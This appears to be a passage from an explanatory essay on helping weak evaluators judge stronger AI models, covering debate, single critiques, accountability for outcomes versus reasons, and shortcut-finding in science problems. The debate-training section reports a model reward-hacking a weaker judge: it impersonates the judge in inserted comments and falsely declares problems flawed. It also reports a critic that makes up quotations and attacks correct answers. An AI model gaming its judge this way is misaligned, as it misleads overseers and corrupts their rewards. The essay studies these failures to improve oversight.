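Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran that test on programming and logic puzzles. A strong model chose an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct.

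Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. This is about the same as the 7-point gain in detection from auditing one answer in ten in the earlier example. Judges rejected no more right answers than before.

In the pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it said. In the other two pairings, the critic had almost no advantage, and having one seems to have made the judges less careful. When these judges reached a correct verdict without a critic, they had worked through the problem themselves 61% to 82% of the time, compared with only 16% to 53% when they had a critic.

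Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. A developer could still use it to decide when to try a critic, by first measuring whether the critic does better than the judge on questions with known answers.

Judges who also read the rebuttals did no better than those who saw only the first statements from both sides. On the programming tasks, a second adviser that argued for its own answer couldn't replace the critic. An evaluator with a limited budget could therefore get one independent critique instead of running a debate.

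### Debate with human judges

People advised by a model don't always outperform it. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In their own first experiment, people who saw a short argument for each answer before questioning the model were right 73% of the time, still no more often than the model alone.

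In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested longer debates on subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They selected judges so that about half started with a false belief about the subject. People who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41% correct to 58%. Those who questioned a single consultant, whose side was assigned at random, went from 51% correct to 49%.

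The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the group that read debates started with lower scores, so it had more room to improve. The difference between the two groups' final scores, 58% and 49%, could be due to chance. Even 58% isn't much better than guessing, so a reward based on one such judge's verdict would still favour many wrong answers.

Combining independent votes and weighting them by confidence brought the judges' accuracy to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate didn't raise it further. Judges were right 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident, but only about 28% of judgements were that confident.

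Carro and colleagues also used AI judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. A useful aid could therefore become harmful if a developer replaced people with a small, cheap judge.

Judges' existing beliefs also matter. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with opposing views about COVID-19 and reported that debate helped them assess claims about it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested AI judges on subjective questions and found that the judges' prior beliefs significantly affected their verdicts. Subjective questions may have no agreed answer that would show whether a debate helped.

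Jones and colleagues give a reason to doubt that true claims will always be more persuasive than false ones. Their human advisers were more persuasive when defending true answers, but this advantage was smaller for the AI model. Across the experiments, the model's false claims were as persuasive as its true ones when the listener had low confidence, and less persuasive than its true ones when the listener was already confident of the truth. The listener heard only one side, so an opponent might have restored the advantage of true claims. But the result suggests that this advantage is smallest when the listener knows least, which is when an evaluator most needs a debate to work.

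### Training a model through debate

Helping a judge once is easier than helping a judge whom a model is learning to exploit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge in place of human raters.)

Without a critic, the trained model soon began winning approval for wrong answers, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It adopted authoritative language, declared some problems flawed, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers contained some impersonation.

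The researchers then trained the same model as a critic too, rewarding it when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the answer key. It then stayed near that peak, which matters more than the two extra points because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

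The critic also learned to bluff. In early trials it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. It still attacked correct solutions despite instructions to confirm them, because it received no reward when the judge accepted one. Against a weaker judge, it made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable.

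The researchers think that players trained with debate will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, but the critic learned slowly.

Debate is best supported when the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks but can verify. When the judge can see everything, one good critique may help as much as a debate, provided the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. Kenton and colleagues' experiment is encouraging evidence that debate can withstand training, but it covered only mathematics, and nobody has shown the same for legal advice or research proposals.

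### Answering for outcomes or for reasons

A single outcome is a poor guide to a consultant's judgement because luck affects the result. Suppose one consultant is right 70% of the time and another guesses and is right 50% of the time. If their errors are independent, there is a 35% chance that only the better consultant is right on a given question, a 15% chance that only the guesser is right, and a 50% chance that they do equally well. A client who compares their last results will therefore have grounds to prefer the better consultant only 35% of the time.

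Advisers can also learn the wrong lesson from outcomes. In a market that rises in 70% of years, an adviser with no other information does best by predicting a rise every year, and he will be right 70% of the time. If he looks for a new method after each miss and ends up predicting a fall at random in 30% of years, he will be right only 58% of the time.

An alternative is to make advisers answer for their reasoning. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on people who expected to justify their judgements, and found that accountability didn't always help. It was most likely to encourage careful, self-critical thinking when people learned of it before forming an opinion, didn't know their audience's views (and so couldn't simply say what it wanted to hear), and expected the audience to be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more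 concerned with how they reached their judgement than with a particular result.

*Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) compared the two kinds of accountability. Accountability for procedure tended to improve people's calibration, while accountability for outcomes tended to make their judgements noisier.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) reached a different conclusion from a much longer experiment in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. The accuracy group forecast more accurately than the reasoning group, and the gap grew over time. The reasoning group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others forecast. People who answered for both were more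 accurate than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

The results are compatible if outcome accountability needs time to work. In a short experiment, people feel the pressure to be right but have little chance to learn what makes them right. Over ten months they see many outcomes, and luck begins to average out. The furniture maker has one outcome in five years, so she is closer to the people in the short experiments.

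Petrocelli (2018) found in *Antecedents of Bullshitting* that people showed less regard for evidence when they felt obliged to have an opinion and expected their audience to tolerate bluffing. The measure relied on self-reports, so it could have missed bluffs that people didn't notice or admit. If the finding holds for paid advisers, a client could reduce bluffing by telling her adviser that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer and that she will ask for evidence.

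Asking for reasons helps only if the evaluator can tell good reasons from bad ones. A client who rewards whatever reasoning sounds best encourages bluffers to prepare more convincing explanations.

### Right answers from the wrong method

Outcomes can mislead an evaluator of AI models even when luck plays no part. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that solve science problems by shortcuts. For example, a problem may be meant to test mathematical analysis, but a model can find the answer by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Every step is correct, but the solution doesn't show that the model can do the analysis.

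Someone who only wants the number has no reason to mind the shortcut, but it matters if she takes the answer as evidence that the model could solve a problem where bisection won't work. Developers take answers this way when they use a test to measure ability.

In the paper, AI judges looked for such shortcuts in 300 solutions. Judges from the Gemini and Claude families each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46% because it interpreted the rules more strictly. Judges also missed shortcuts on problems that were too hard for them, so judging the method can require as much expertise as judging the answer. A tool that looked only for incorrect steps was no substitute, since only about 42% of the solutions it flagged had used a shortcut.

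### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Strongest evidence | When nobody can establish the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated consequences | Building and testing a simulator | Better purchases by people in a simulated shop | Nobody can test the simulator |
| Random expert audits | Experts' time | The arithmetic of deterrence | Experts can't recognise the errors either |
| One critique | One more model response, and time to check it | Bugs that experienced programmers had missed | Can still expose contradictions and false details |
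| Debate | Two debaters, and a judge's time | More accurate judges when the text was hidden | Can still expose contradictions, but may favour the better arguer |
| Quotation checking | Almost nothing | Part of the successful debates | Still confirms who said what |
| Answering for reasons | Time and expertise to assess them | Mixed results from experiments on people | Still possible, but may reward plausible explanations |

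An evaluator with a small budget could start with quotation checking and a single critique, because both are cheap and she can confirm much of what they find. Expert audits cost more but also show how many errors the cheaper methods miss. Simulations make the most sense when outcomes are late but follow rules that someone has already tested. If luck makes outcomes hard to interpret, she needs more of them or a well-informed review of the reasoning.

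None of these methods can supply knowledge that nobody has. Some can still catch wrong answers, because an answer that contradicts itself or relies on an invented source is suspect even when nobody knows the truth. But a developer who trained a model against such checks would penalise only the errors the checks catch, so consistent, well-sourced mistakes could become a larger share of those that remain.

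The furniture maker could ask each consultant to criticise the other's forecast. The cautious one might point out that the growth curve begins just after a recession, and the furniture maker could then look up the earlier figures. She could also check that the reports they quote exist, and ask an economist to go through their assumptions. She still wouldn't know what demand will be in five years, but she might discover that one of them had made up his evidence.
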